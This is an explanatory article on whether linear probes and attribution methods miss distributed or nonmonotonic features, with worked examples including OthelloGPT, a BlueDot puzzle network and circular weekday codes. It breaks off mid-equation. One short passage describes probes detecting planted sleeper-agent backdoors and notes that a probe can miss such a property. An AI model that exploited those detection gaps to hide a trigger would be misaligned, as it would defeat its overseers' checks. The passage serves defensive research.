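# Do linear probes and attribution miss distributed and nonmonotonic features in neural networks?

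## Probes, attribution and what it means to miss a feature

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units, also called neurons, and each unit outputs a number, its activation, for a given input. The activations of one layer form a vector, often with thousands of entries, that later layers use in their own computations. Training determines what these numbers represent, not a programmer, so researchers have to work out afterwards what a network has learned. This field of research is called interpretability.

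Linear probes and gradient attribution are the cheapest tools it has. Both rest on first-order relations: a probe adds up activations with fixed weights, and a gradient replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around one point. Hence the suspicion that both overlook two sorts of feature, those that a network spreads thinly over many units and those whose relation to the activations rises and then falls. (Geneticists have a similar worry about genome-wide association studies, which test genetic variants one at a time.)

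A component is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a single neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head, the part of a transformer (the design behind today's language models) that moves information between words. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the activations carry information about, such as "this sentence is in French" or "the running total is 12". Usage varies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the word for a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. The broader sense suits a study of missed features better,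 because the narrower one excludes anything that a network holds but never uses.

### What each method asks

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that predicts a feature from a network's frozen activations. The researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, records the activation vector $h$ at some layer, and fits weights $W$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

matches the labels, where $g$ only converts the raw score into a prediction. The network itself never changes. A score on fresh examples then answers one question: can a weighted sum of this layer's activations recover the property? The idea came from neuroscience, where researchers decode brain recordings in the same way, as Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, recount. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*,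 brought the linear version to object-recognition networks and found that classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. Language models are the usual subject now. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that, after some preprocessing of the activations, tells true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024.

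Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the network's output changes, the output depended on that component.

Activation patching is more specific. It replaces a component's activation with the value the same component had on another input. Take a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and copy into one attention head the activation that head had when the prompt named Italy. If the answer drifts towards "Rome", that head carries some of what distinguishes the two prompts. Barez and colleagues write the effect of patching a set of components $S$ on input $x$ as

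$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the network, $\tilde{h}_S$ is the borrowed activation and $M$ is a number computed from the output, for instance how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome".

Patching needs a fresh run of the network for everything it tests, and a large model has a great many components and even more connections between them. Attribution is a way round the cost. In general it means assigning each input or component a share of the responsibility for an output, and the share usually comes from a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes. Attribution patching multiplies that rate by the change that patching would have made:

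$$s \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h} \cdot \left(h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corrupt}}\right).$$

Here "clean" is the original input and "corrupt" is the input that supplies the replacement. The approximation is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, so it is exact for linear functions and an estimate for others. Barez and colleagues describe a version that scores every connection in the network with two forward passes and one backward pass. Integrated gradients, an older variant, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one, which makes it less dependent on the slope at any single point.

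### Information that is present and information the network uses

These methods can disagree about the same neuron without any of them being wrong. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a tiny network that takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and returns their sum. Its three hidden neurons hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, with output weights of 0, 1 and 0. A probe can read $i+j$ perfectly from the first neuron. But because that neuron's output weight is 0, ablating or patching it doesn't change the output, and the output's gradient with respect to it is zero.

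Training can produce the same situation. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander and colleagues (2020) ran controlled tests on synthetic data and found that probes could extract a property from the network's sentence representations with high accuracy even when the task did not require it. Those experiments used an earlier generation of models, but the caution persists in later work. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues (2025) treat a successful probe as a source of hypotheses about what a network uses, which interventions must then confirm. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) distinguishes correlational probing, which tests whether a property is present, from causal probing, which tests whether and how the model uses it.

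It is hard to show that a network does *not* use a piece of information. Amnesic probing fits a probe, deletes the direction in activation space that the probe relies on, and measures the effect on the network's behaviour. If performance drops, the deleted information probably mattered, provided the deletion removed nothing else. But Barez and colleagues point out that a network may maintain its performance because it has a second copy of the information or another route to the same answer.

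Attribution scores components but doesn't identify the features they carry. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with another adding network, in which one neuron computes 3 + 4, a second computes 5 + 2, and the output is 14. Integrated gradients gives each neuron a score of 7. These scores correctly measure how much each neuron contributes, but they don't show which sum each one computes. So "attribution missed the feature" means that a component carried the feature and the output depended on that component, but the component still got a low score. A probe misses a feature when the feature is present in the layer but the probe fails to predict it.

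### Monotonic or not, localised or not

A relation between two quantities is monotonic if more of one always goes with more of the other, or always with less. It is nonmonotonic if it changes direction, for example by rising and then falling. Nonmonotonic is a narrower term than "nonlinear". A neuron whose activation rises with a quantity and then levels off is nonlinear, but a single cut-off on its activation still separates low values of the quantity from high ones. If the activation rises and then falls, a low value and a high value can produce the same activation.

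A probe depends on the relation between the activations and the feature, while attribution depends on the relation between a component's activation and the network's output. In the same network, one of these relations can be well behaved when the other is not.

The other distinction is between localised features, which depend on one or a few units, and distributed features, which depend on many units that each contribute little. The two distinctions are independent, so all four combinations can occur.

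| | Localised | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| **Monotonic** | One neuron is strongly active on the word "blue" and near zero otherwise. | A thousand neurons are each very slightly more active when a review is favourable. |
| **Nonmonotonic** | One neuron's activation grows with sentence length, and the feature is "medium length": true in the middle of the range, false at both ends. | The days of the week lie around a circle in a plane that cuts across many neurons, so a neuron's activation rises and then falls as the week goes on. |

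Three of these are invented for illustration, but Lee and colleagues list the circle among the findings for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two open language models. How common such codes are is a separate question that bears on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks store features as directions in activation space.

The circle also shows why it helps to state exactly what a probe should predict. A linear classifier can in principle pick out Wednesday, because a straight line can separate one point of a circle from the rest. But a linear regression onto the day's number, one to seven, does badly on the same activations, because day seven sits next to day one.

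### Three senses of "distributed"

Writers use "distributed" for at least three situations, and the methods cope with them very differently.

A feature may be spread over the neurons of one layer. Nothing in the form of a linear probe makes it favour localised features, though this is a common misconception. The probe takes a weighted sum over every neuron in the layer, so it can combine many faint signals. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation when a feature is present, with independent noise. The best cut-off on any single neuron classifies about 52% of balanced examples correctly, while the best cut-off on the sum of all 1,000 classifies about 94% correctly. The gain may be smaller in practice, because real neurons have correlated noise and real probes must estimate their weights from limited data. Ivanova and colleagues accordingly recommend predicting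 each unit from the feature to find individual units that the feature drives strongly, and predicting the feature from the whole layer where the information is spread broadly.

Methods that score units one at a time and keep only the highest scorers do favour localised correlates. A test of single neurons would discard all 1,000 in the example above. Automatic circuit discovery, an algorithm that uses patching to find which connections a task needs, drops any connection whose measured effect falls below a threshold, and users of the gradient-based version often keep only the highest-scoring connections. This can discard many small contributions even if every score is accurate. Similarly, if someone ranks a probe's weights and reports the ten largest as "the neurons for" a feature, they leave out most of the feature even though the probe found it.

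A feature may instead be spread over several components and layers. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, which a language model may encode in a complex way across both. Researchers have found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but the model may also encode refusal elsewhere. A probe reads only the layer it is applied to. This is less limiting in a transformer, because each attention head and feed-forward block adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and a probe on that total reads the sum of what earlier components have added. Component scores are less reliable for distributed features, because when two components back each other up, ablating either one may change nothing. According to Barez and colleagues, a discovered circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, which leaves a good deal to components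 outside it.

The network may also use different mechanisms for different inputs. Each input may then involve only a few components, even if many are involved across the dataset. Researchers usually average component scores over a set of prompts to reduce noise. If a component decides the answer on two prompts in a hundred and does nothing on the others, its average score is a fiftieth of its score on those two. Barez and colleagues describe recent methods that find a separate circuit for each prompt, partly because the relevant computation can vary so much between natural-language queries. Linear probes have a similar problem, since a probe fits one set of weights to all inputs, and a direction that marks the feature in one context may not mark it in another.

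### Underdetection, and why a null result cannot measure it

Underdetection is a method's failure to report features or components that are present and matter. As a quantity it is a false-negative rate:

$$\text{underdetection} = \frac{\text{missed}}{\text{missed} + \text{found}},$$

where both counts run over the true features only. The denominator is the trouble. It requires a list of what is really in the network, and in a trained model that list is what the researcher was hoping to get from the method.

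Early probing researchers tended to skip this step. Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes several studies from the preceding years that took a low probe score to mean that the network did not represent the property, or not in a usable way. Barez and colleagues now list that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing, because a low score may mean that the property is absent, that it is present in a form no weighted sum can read, or that the researcher labelled the wrong thing. Wrong labels were the problem with OthelloGPT, a small model trained on game records from the board game Othello. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes that sorted the stones into black and white reached only 62–75% accuracy, which could have been mistaken for evidence of a nonlinear code. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours" from the point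 of view of the player to move, and linear probes reached 99%.

Null results still have some value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if every attempted probe fails, the failure is strong though defeasible evidence that the information is missing. That seems right, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often those probes succeed when the feature is there. Suppose the odds that a feature is present start out even and the probes never give false alarms. If the probes detect 90% of the features that exist, their failure raises the probability of absence to about 91%. If they detect half, it rises only to about 67%. This detection rate, which is one minus the underdetection rate, can't be estimated from null results alone. It has to be measured on cases where the feature is already known to be present.

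Researchers already use probes to check models for unwanted properties. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used them to detect planted "sleeper agent" behaviour, which a trigger in the prompt sets off, and scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance. When nobody planted the property, researchers can't tell from the probe alone whether a model passed because it lacks the property or because the probe missed it.

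## Why a linear probe can miss a nonmonotonic feature

A linear probe gives each unit a single weight, so a unit on its own helps only if its activation tends to be higher or lower when the feature is present. The probe can miss a feature that corresponds to the middle of a unit's range, like "medium length" in the earlier example, because inputs with and without the feature can have the same average activation.

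### Equal averages leave nothing to fit

Most probes for yes-or-no features are logistic regressions. Such a probe turns its weighted sum into a probability, $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise the logistic loss $L$, which is the average over the inputs of minus the logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the correct answer. A confident wrong answer adds far more to the loss than an uncertain one.

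Write $y = 1$ for inputs with the feature and $y = 0$ for the rest, $p$ for the share of inputs with the feature, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the average activation vectors with and without it. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(w \cdot h + b) - y)\,h\big].$$

Now set every weight to zero and choose $b$ so that the probe outputs $p$ whatever the input. The slope becomes

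$$p\,\mathbb{E}[h] - \mathbb{E}[y h] = p(1-p)(\mu_0 - \mu_1).$$

If the two averages are equal, this is zero, and so is the slope with respect to $b$. Because the logistic loss is convex, a point where the slope is zero must be a minimum. The best possible logistic probe therefore gives every input the same probability, whatever its activations. More training data or a better optimiser won't change this.

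Conversely, if the averages differ in any direction, the slope in that direction isn't zero and the probe can improve on the constant guess. A probe fitted by least squares also fails when the averages are equal, because its weights depend on the labels only through $\mu_1 - \mu_0$. In a finite sample the averages almost never match exactly, so a real probe fits small weights to noise and scores about chance on fresh examples.

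A linear probe can still detect some nonmonotonic features. For example, a linear classifier can pick out Wednesday from the circle of weekdays because Wednesday sits off-centre. But if a network placed the twelve months evenly around a circle, a linear probe for "odd-numbered month" would get no signal from that plane, because the odd and even months would each form a hexagon around the same centre.

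### A band in the middle of a bell curve

In a simple example, a single activation $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the feature is present when $|x| < 0.674$. A quarter of the distribution lies beyond each limit, so half of all inputs have the feature. By symmetry, the mean of $x$ is zero whether or not the feature is present.

A common score for probes is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen input with the feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen input without it. A random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. Ranking the inputs by $x$ gives an AUC of exactly 0.5, since half of the inputs without the feature lie below the band and half above it. Ranking them by $x^2$, smallest first, separates the groups perfectly, so $x$ contains all the information needed to detect the feature, even though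 no multiple of $x$ can separate the groups.

A single cut-off on $x$ can still be right 75% of the time. Predicting "present" whenever $x > -0.674$ is correct for the lowest quarter of inputs and the middle half, and wrong only for the top quarter. The fitted logistic probe doesn't find this rule, because it would have to give higher probabilities to larger values of $x$. The largest values all belong to inputs without the feature, so the probe's most confident predictions of "present" would be wrong and would add the most to the loss. This increase at the high end cancels the reduction in loss at the low end.

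So the same data set gives an AUC of 0.5, an accuracy of 50% for the fitted probe and an accuracy of 75% for the best cut-off. A researcher might report a weakly linear feature based on the best cut-off, or no feature at all based on the AUC. Accuracy can also be misleading when a feature is rare, because if 10% of inputs have the feature, a probe that always outputs "absent" is right 90% of the time.

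The AUC of 0.5 also depends on the band being centered on the median of $x$. If the band still covers half of the inputs but starts at the 30th percentile instead of the 25th, the AUC rises to 0.6. It is 0.8 if the band starts at the 40th percentile, and 1 if it starts at the 50th, where the band covers the upper half of the inputs and the relation is monotonic. Complete misses are therefore the extreme case, and many nonmonotonic features should produce a mediocre score instead of one at chance.

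### Two bits that cancel

The same failure can occur when no unit has a middle range. Suppose a layer holds two independent bits, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and the feature is their exclusive or (XOR), which is present when the bits differ. Inputs with the feature sit at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and inputs without it sit at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Both groups average to $(0,0)$, so a logistic probe stays at zero weights. Every weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ has an AUC of 0.5. The best straight line classifies three of the four points correctly, which is again 75%, while the product $ab$ separates the two groups exactly.

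Among inputs with $b = -1$, the feature is present exactly when $a = 1$, and among inputs with $b = 1$, it is present exactly when $a = -1$. So $a$ predicts the feature perfectly within each half, but with opposite signs, and the effects cancel when the halves are pooled. The additive effect of $a$, meaning the average change in the outcome when $a$ changes, taken over the states of $b$, is therefore zero.

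The choice of inputs can therefore determine whether a linear probe misses the feature. If $b$ is $-1$ in 60% of the inputs instead of 50%, the cancellation is incomplete and $a$ alone predicts the feature with 60% accuracy. If a researcher probes only on inputs where $b$ is constant, the feature looks perfectly linear.

### The BlueDot puzzle

A small network built for a competition has a feature of this kind, and entrants have analysed it in some detail. In *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a classifier for short texts. A frozen sentence encoder turns each text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer network then makes eight yes-or-no predictions, including whether the text is a question and whether it mentions a food, a country or a person. All eight predictions are more than 95% accurate. BlueDot told entrants that seven of the features are linear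 at one 64-unit hidden layer and one is not, and asked them to identify the nonlinear feature and explain how the network represents it.

One solver, writing in 2026, trained two probes for each feature: a logistic regression and a small nonlinear network with one hidden layer. For seven features, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the nonlinear probe had an AUC of 0.987.

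The solver then tried possible explanations, starting with the easiest to test. The first was that "country" was a logical combination of two other labels, so the network would not have to represent it separately. Of 63 combinations (AND, OR and XOR for each pair of the other seven features), the best agreed with the country label only 51.2% of the time, which ruled this out. The second was that the country sentences formed one cluster. Assigning each sentence to the class with the nearer average gave 49.5% accuracy, as one would expect if the averages coincide. The length of the activation vector was a better predictor. Sentences that mention a country had shorter vectors, and ranking by shortness gave an AUC of 0.79. Distance from the centre evidently mattered, though not equally in all directions.

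A quadratic probe can fit a nonmonotonic feature. The solver kept the eight directions in which the activations vary most, added all their squares and pairwise products, and fitted a logistic regression to all of these terms. The AUC rose to 0.973. The quadratic part of the probe has the form $h^\top A h$, and the eigenvalues of $A$ show how strongly the score curves along each of several perpendicular axes. The largest eigenvalue in absolute value was $-8.47$, the next was $-2.58$, and the other six were below 1. Because the largest is negative, the score for "country" falls as a sentence moves away from zero in either direction along that axis. Position on this axis alone predicted the country label with an AUC of 0.944.

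The axis was close to the direction of the linear probe for "food", with a cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical directions. The solver projected the activations onto the food direction and squared the result, and this single number predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976. A positive projection means that the text mentions food, a negative one means that it doesn't, and one close to zero, whether positive or negative, means that it mentions a country. The two labels are unrelated in the data, since the 1,500 test sentences fall almost evenly into the four combinations, with 365 to 386 in each.

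This is the band in the bell curve, and it is also XOR. Mentioning a country lowers the projection for texts about food and raises it for other texts. Another solver found the country direction within one of these two groups and flipped its sign for the other, which raised a linear probe's accuracy from 43% to 93%. The solver who ruled out XOR at the start had only ruled out that the country *label* could be worked out from other labels.

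The network also uses this code. A third solver moved activations towards or away from the centre of a plane and left everything else unchanged. Moving activations inwards for sentences that mention no country flipped the network's country prediction in 82.1% of cases, and moving them outwards for sentences that mention a country flipped it in 99.2%. The other seven predictions changed in about 1% of cases or fewer. In this analysis, the relevant region is a two-dimensional ellipse, and food and the sentiment of the text both vary around it, so the single food axis is a good approximation but probably not the whole code.

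BlueDot deliberately built this feature into the network, which the puzzle page describes as an exception to how most networks represent features. The network therefore shows that such a code can exist, but it isn't evidence of how often training produces one unprompted. Researchers have separately reported circles and magnitude codes in ordinary trained networks. In BlueDot's network, linear probes missed "country" at only one layer, and they read it with 99% accuracy one layer earlier and 96% one layer later.

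### Why wide layers make complete misses harder

In the bell-curve example, the probe read a single number. It could instead read two rectified linear units (ReLUs), the standard building block of many networks. One outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for $-x$. The first unit's average activation is about 0.16 when the feature is present and 0.64 when it is absent, so the averages no longer match. The two units sum to $|x|$, so a linear probe on the pair is perfect.

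Neither unit had to learn anything about the feature. They just bend, and a weighted sum of enough bends can imitate almost any smooth curve. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, turn this old result from the theory of random features into a statement about probes. Take $d$ units whose parameters someone draws at random and never trains, and suppose that the $k$ quantities a researcher wants to read are within reach of such units. Then for any permitted error $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, a linear probe with an expected squared error of at most $\epsilon$ exists with probability at least $1 - \delta$ as soon as

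$$d \ge \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}.$$

Here $K$ bounds the size of a unit's output, and $R$ measures how complicated the target quantities are when expressed in terms of these units.

"Within reach" means that each target can be written as an average over all possible random units, each multiplied by some coefficient. A layer with $d$ random units is a sample from that population, so the weighted sum over the layer is a sample average. Its expected value is the target, and its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. The bound follows from adding up the errors for the $k$ targets and applying Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can greatly exceed its average. Halving the permitted error doubles the required width.

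The band's sharp edges don't matter for classification, because the probe only needs a smooth score, such as $x^2$, that is lower inside the band than outside.

A linear probe fails completely only if, on every unit in the layer, the average activation is the same with and without the feature. Each additional unit that bends in a new place makes such a complete match less likely. The BlueDot network fits this account. Before the ReLU step of the puzzle layer, 53 of the 64 units are negative for nearly every sentence, and a linear probe on those 53 detects "country" with 98% accuracy. The ReLU removes this information by setting negative values to zero. A linear probe on the remaining 11 units scores 48%, because they are too few or bend in the wrong places to separate the averages.

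Kutluozen and colleagues tested how far the theorem applies at practical widths, using DINOv3, an image model whose activation vectors have 768 entries in the version they used. They drew scenes with people and animals at known positions and used linear probes to predict the twelve position coordinates. The probes reached an $R^2$, the fraction of the variance in the coordinates that they predict, of 0.88 on the trained model. On an untrained copy with random weights they reached 0.33, or 0.66 after the researchers tuned the probe's penalty on large weights. The untrained copy did much worse on the small animals than on the people. Random nonlinearities therefore make much of the position information linearly readable at this width, but not all of it.

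The same theorem weakens the evidence from a *successful* probe. If random weights can make a property linearly readable, then a high score doesn't show that the network organises its activations around that property. To tell the difference, Kutluozen and colleagues turn the probe round. The usual, forward $R^2$ measures how well the activations predict the property. The reverse $R^2$ measures how much of the variance in the activations the property predicts. Suppose a layer holds $k$ properties in $k$ units, each with variance 1, and fills another $M$ units with unrelated material of variance $s^2$. The forward $R^2$ is 1, since the probe can ignore the rest, but the reverse is

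$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = \frac{k}{k + s^2 M}.$$

With two properties and a thousand other units of the same variance, that is 0.002.

Their simulation starts from two hidden numbers, drawn uniformly from a square. A fixed set of 256 random cosine waves scrambles them, and a two-layer ReLU network receives only the scrambled version. One network keeps its random initial weights. Two others learn to report the hidden numbers through a linear output layer, one of them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These are the results at a width of 1,024 units:

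| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Random weights | 1.000 | about 0.2 |

The random network already had a forward score close to 1 at a width of about 100, so the ordinary probe can't distinguish a network that has learned the two numbers from one that has learned nothing. Weight decay accounts for the difference between the trained networks, probably because an output layer needs large weights to read a faint direction. A penalty on those weights pushes the hidden numbers into the directions where the activations vary most.

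Trained image models fall between the extremes. On raw activations, DINOv3 had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.18 for the positions, compared with 0.02 for the untrained copy. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because twelve coordinates cannot account for variance spread over hundreds of directions. But on photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, DINOv3 and CLIP, another image model, still reached only 28–36% of the highest value possible for any linear code for the same number of factors. Untrained copies reached 7–11%.

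This reverse test can't find what a forward probe misses, because it is also linear. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a factor which a network encodes faithfully along a curve also gets a low score. The test does give a reason to interpret both high and low probe scores with care. A high score may reflect only the width of the layer, and a score at chance means that the averages coincided in every direction in the layer.

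### OthelloGPT and the wrong label

OthelloGPT is the best-known case of a linear probe missing something in a network that wasn't built to make the probe fail. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer with 512-entry activation vectors on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so a square can change colour many times. The model received only the list of moves and had to predict a legal next one. Its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

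Li and colleagues tested whether the model represented the state of the board. For each square, they trained a probe to classify the square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer. The same probes had an error of 27–29% on a copy of the model with random weights, so training the model had lowered the error by only five to seven percentage points. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had an error as low as 1.7% on the trained model and about 26% on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation had no simple linear form.

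As with the bell curve, the linear probes' accuracy of 77–80% makes their failure look smaller than it was. On average, 53% of squares are empty, and whether a square is occupied depends in a simple, linear way on the moves so far. By a rough calculation, a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right about 76% of the time. The linear probes did only slightly better, which suggests they had picked up very little about colour.

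The nonlinear probes had found something that the model uses. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe reported a board with one disc changed, and the model's next move then tended to be legal on the altered board. A nonlinear code was a reasonable reading at that point, but interpretability researchers disagreed about it. Nanda writes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Chris Olah had predicted the probe was computing colour from something linear underneath, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected a truly nonlinear representation.

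Nanda found the answer by looking at single neurons, some of which were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 when the move number was odd, and to the same squares with the colours swapped when it was even. These are the same pattern if each disc is described as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The model has to produce moves for both sides under the same rules, so it needs to represent which discs belong to the player about to move.

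Let $m = 1$ for a disc that belongs to the player to move and $m = -1$ for the opponent's, and let $t = 1$ when black is to move and $t = -1$ when white is. The disc is black when $mt = 1$ and white when $mt = -1$, so colour is the XOR of $m$ and $t$. The model has a direction for $m$. Since the turn alternates, discs of either colour are "mine" about half of the time and "theirs" the other half. The average of $m$ is therefore nearly the same for both colours, and a linear probe trained on colour gets almost no information from the direction for $m$. Nanda called this "a pathological example for linear probes" and guessed that the nonlinear probe had extracted both bits and combined them, which nonlinear probes can do whether or not the network does.

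Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then tested the idea systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty".

| Probe | Labels | Random weights | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 71–73% | 77–80% |
| Nonlinear (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 74–75% | 89–98% |
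| Linear (Nanda and colleagues) | mine, yours, empty | – | 91–99.6% |

The ranges cover the layers of the model. The table omits the score that Nanda and colleagues give for a network with random weights because, at 34–37%, it is lower than the 53% for always answering "empty". The baseline from Li and colleagues is therefore safer to compare with.

Adding linear directions to the activations can also change the model's predictions. Nanda and colleagues used this method to change the owner of a disc in 1,000 positions, then counted how many of the model's predicted moves were wrong for the altered board. The average was 2.72 errors per position without any intervention, 0.12 with nonlinear edits, and 0.10 with the linear addition. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers (2023)* similarly reports a linear board code that generally gets stronger with depth in the deeper models and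 begins to influence the predicted moves about halfway through the network.

These are older results from a small model on a well-defined task, and they don't settle what large language models do. Kutluozen and colleagues have since proposed running their reverse test on the published board-state probes, which would show how much of the model's activity the board accounts for. But the original miss clearly came from the label, and the researchers could have caught it with the same linear probes and labels by training on odd-numbered moves alone. When Nanda did this, the probes were almost perfectly accurate, and those for even-numbered moves pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction.

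## How often trained networks encode features nonlinearly

BlueDot built its nonlinear feature on purpose, and OthelloGPT's board representation turned out to be linear once Nanda changed the labels. Neither case shows how often ordinary training produces features that a linear probe can't detect, and nobody has measured that rate. The evidence comes from particular features in particular models, and researchers disagree about how far it generalises.

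### Two versions of the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store features as directions in activation space. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak version, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong version, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative.

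Lee and colleagues paraphrase the strong version as a claim about all features, which a single counterexample would refute. Smith's wording allows exceptions, so refuting it would require some idea of how common they are. The weak version covers only "some" features, so its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as not one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing narrower claims, each about a specific model, layer, feature and data set.

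Calling a feature a "direction" can also mean two different things. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah writes that his team's earlier definition combined two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly, meaning that the vectors of two features add when both are present, and that a feature's vector gets longer but keeps its direction as the feature gets more intense. Olah thinks the second claim matters far more, because most interpretability methods could be adapted to features with two or three dimensions, but much of the field would have to start again if features didn't add and scale.

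The most common argument for linear codes is that later layers can read them easily. Each layer starts by taking weighted sums of its input, so a later unit can pick up a feature stored along a direction in one step. Lee and colleagues call this explanation largely speculative.

A commenter on the speculative 2023 essay *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* suggests, without proof, that linear codes are the most robust under superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Because the directions overlap, other active features interfere with reading any one of them. If a feature has strength $a$ and the interference is $e$, a linear reading gives $a + e$, so the error doesn't depend on $a$. A squared reading gives $a^2 + 2ae + e^2$, so the error grows with $a$.

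The last layer of a language model scores each possible next word by a weighted sum of activations, and a mathematical result shows that training on those scores promotes a linear arrangement there. The result doesn't cover earlier layers, although researchers often cite it as if it did. Lee and colleagues note that experiments show the opposite of what this result would suggest, with the clearest linear codes tending to appear in middle layers and the nonlinear ones most often in the last.

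The 2023 essay also collects circumstantial evidence, for example that people can average the weights of two image models and get a working model. Its author guesses in the comments that feature representations are about 90% linear, but calls the number completely uncalibrated.

### Circles

Some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, a well-known exception to one-dimensional features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models compute with this circle, using 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, which is close to guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able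 to do arithmetic with it.

For the two models that could do the task, Engels and colleagues took the activations on the day word, kept the five directions in which they varied most, and fitted a linear map from these onto the points

$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of the day. They then moved the activations to the point for a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts. In early layers this pushed the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole layer did. They also tried points throughout the disc and beyond its edge, and found that the angle encodes the day. The circle even has room between the days: "very early on Tuesday" lands a little towards Monday.

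A linear probe can read all this, because the fitted map is a linear probe with two outputs. Only features scattered around the circle, such as whether a month is odd-numbered, are hard to read from such a plane. A researcher who expects one direction per feature could also find the two coordinates separately and not notice that they belong together.

The circle is a linear representation by Olah's definition. In GPT-2 the radius tracks the intensity of the feature, so the full shape is closer to a cone, which fits his rule that scaling represents intensity. Engels and colleagues accept this in the revised version of their paper and say they mean only that the features are not one-dimensional. Lee and colleagues still list the circle as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis, though the disagreement is about terminology rather than geometry.

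### The onion code

A much simpler network did use a code that linear probes fail to decode. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one item at a time and store all their information about earlier items in one vector. Each network read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then had to repeat them. Networks of every size reproduced at least 95% of the sequences exactly, so the vector must have contained the whole sequence.

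Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position had its own set of directions. To test this, they learned a rotation of the vector, assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position, and copied the coordinates for some positions from another sequence. The intervention succeeded if the network then repeated the sequence with exactly those symbols replaced. They next guessed that the network stored pairs of neighbouring symbols in this way. Both guesses failed in the smallest networks.

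The third guess came from looking at the network's gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the memory. In the small networks, all the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so later symbols entered at a smaller scale. Roughly, the memory is

$$h \approx s_1 e(i_1) + s_2 e(i_2) + s_3 e(i_3) + \dots,$$

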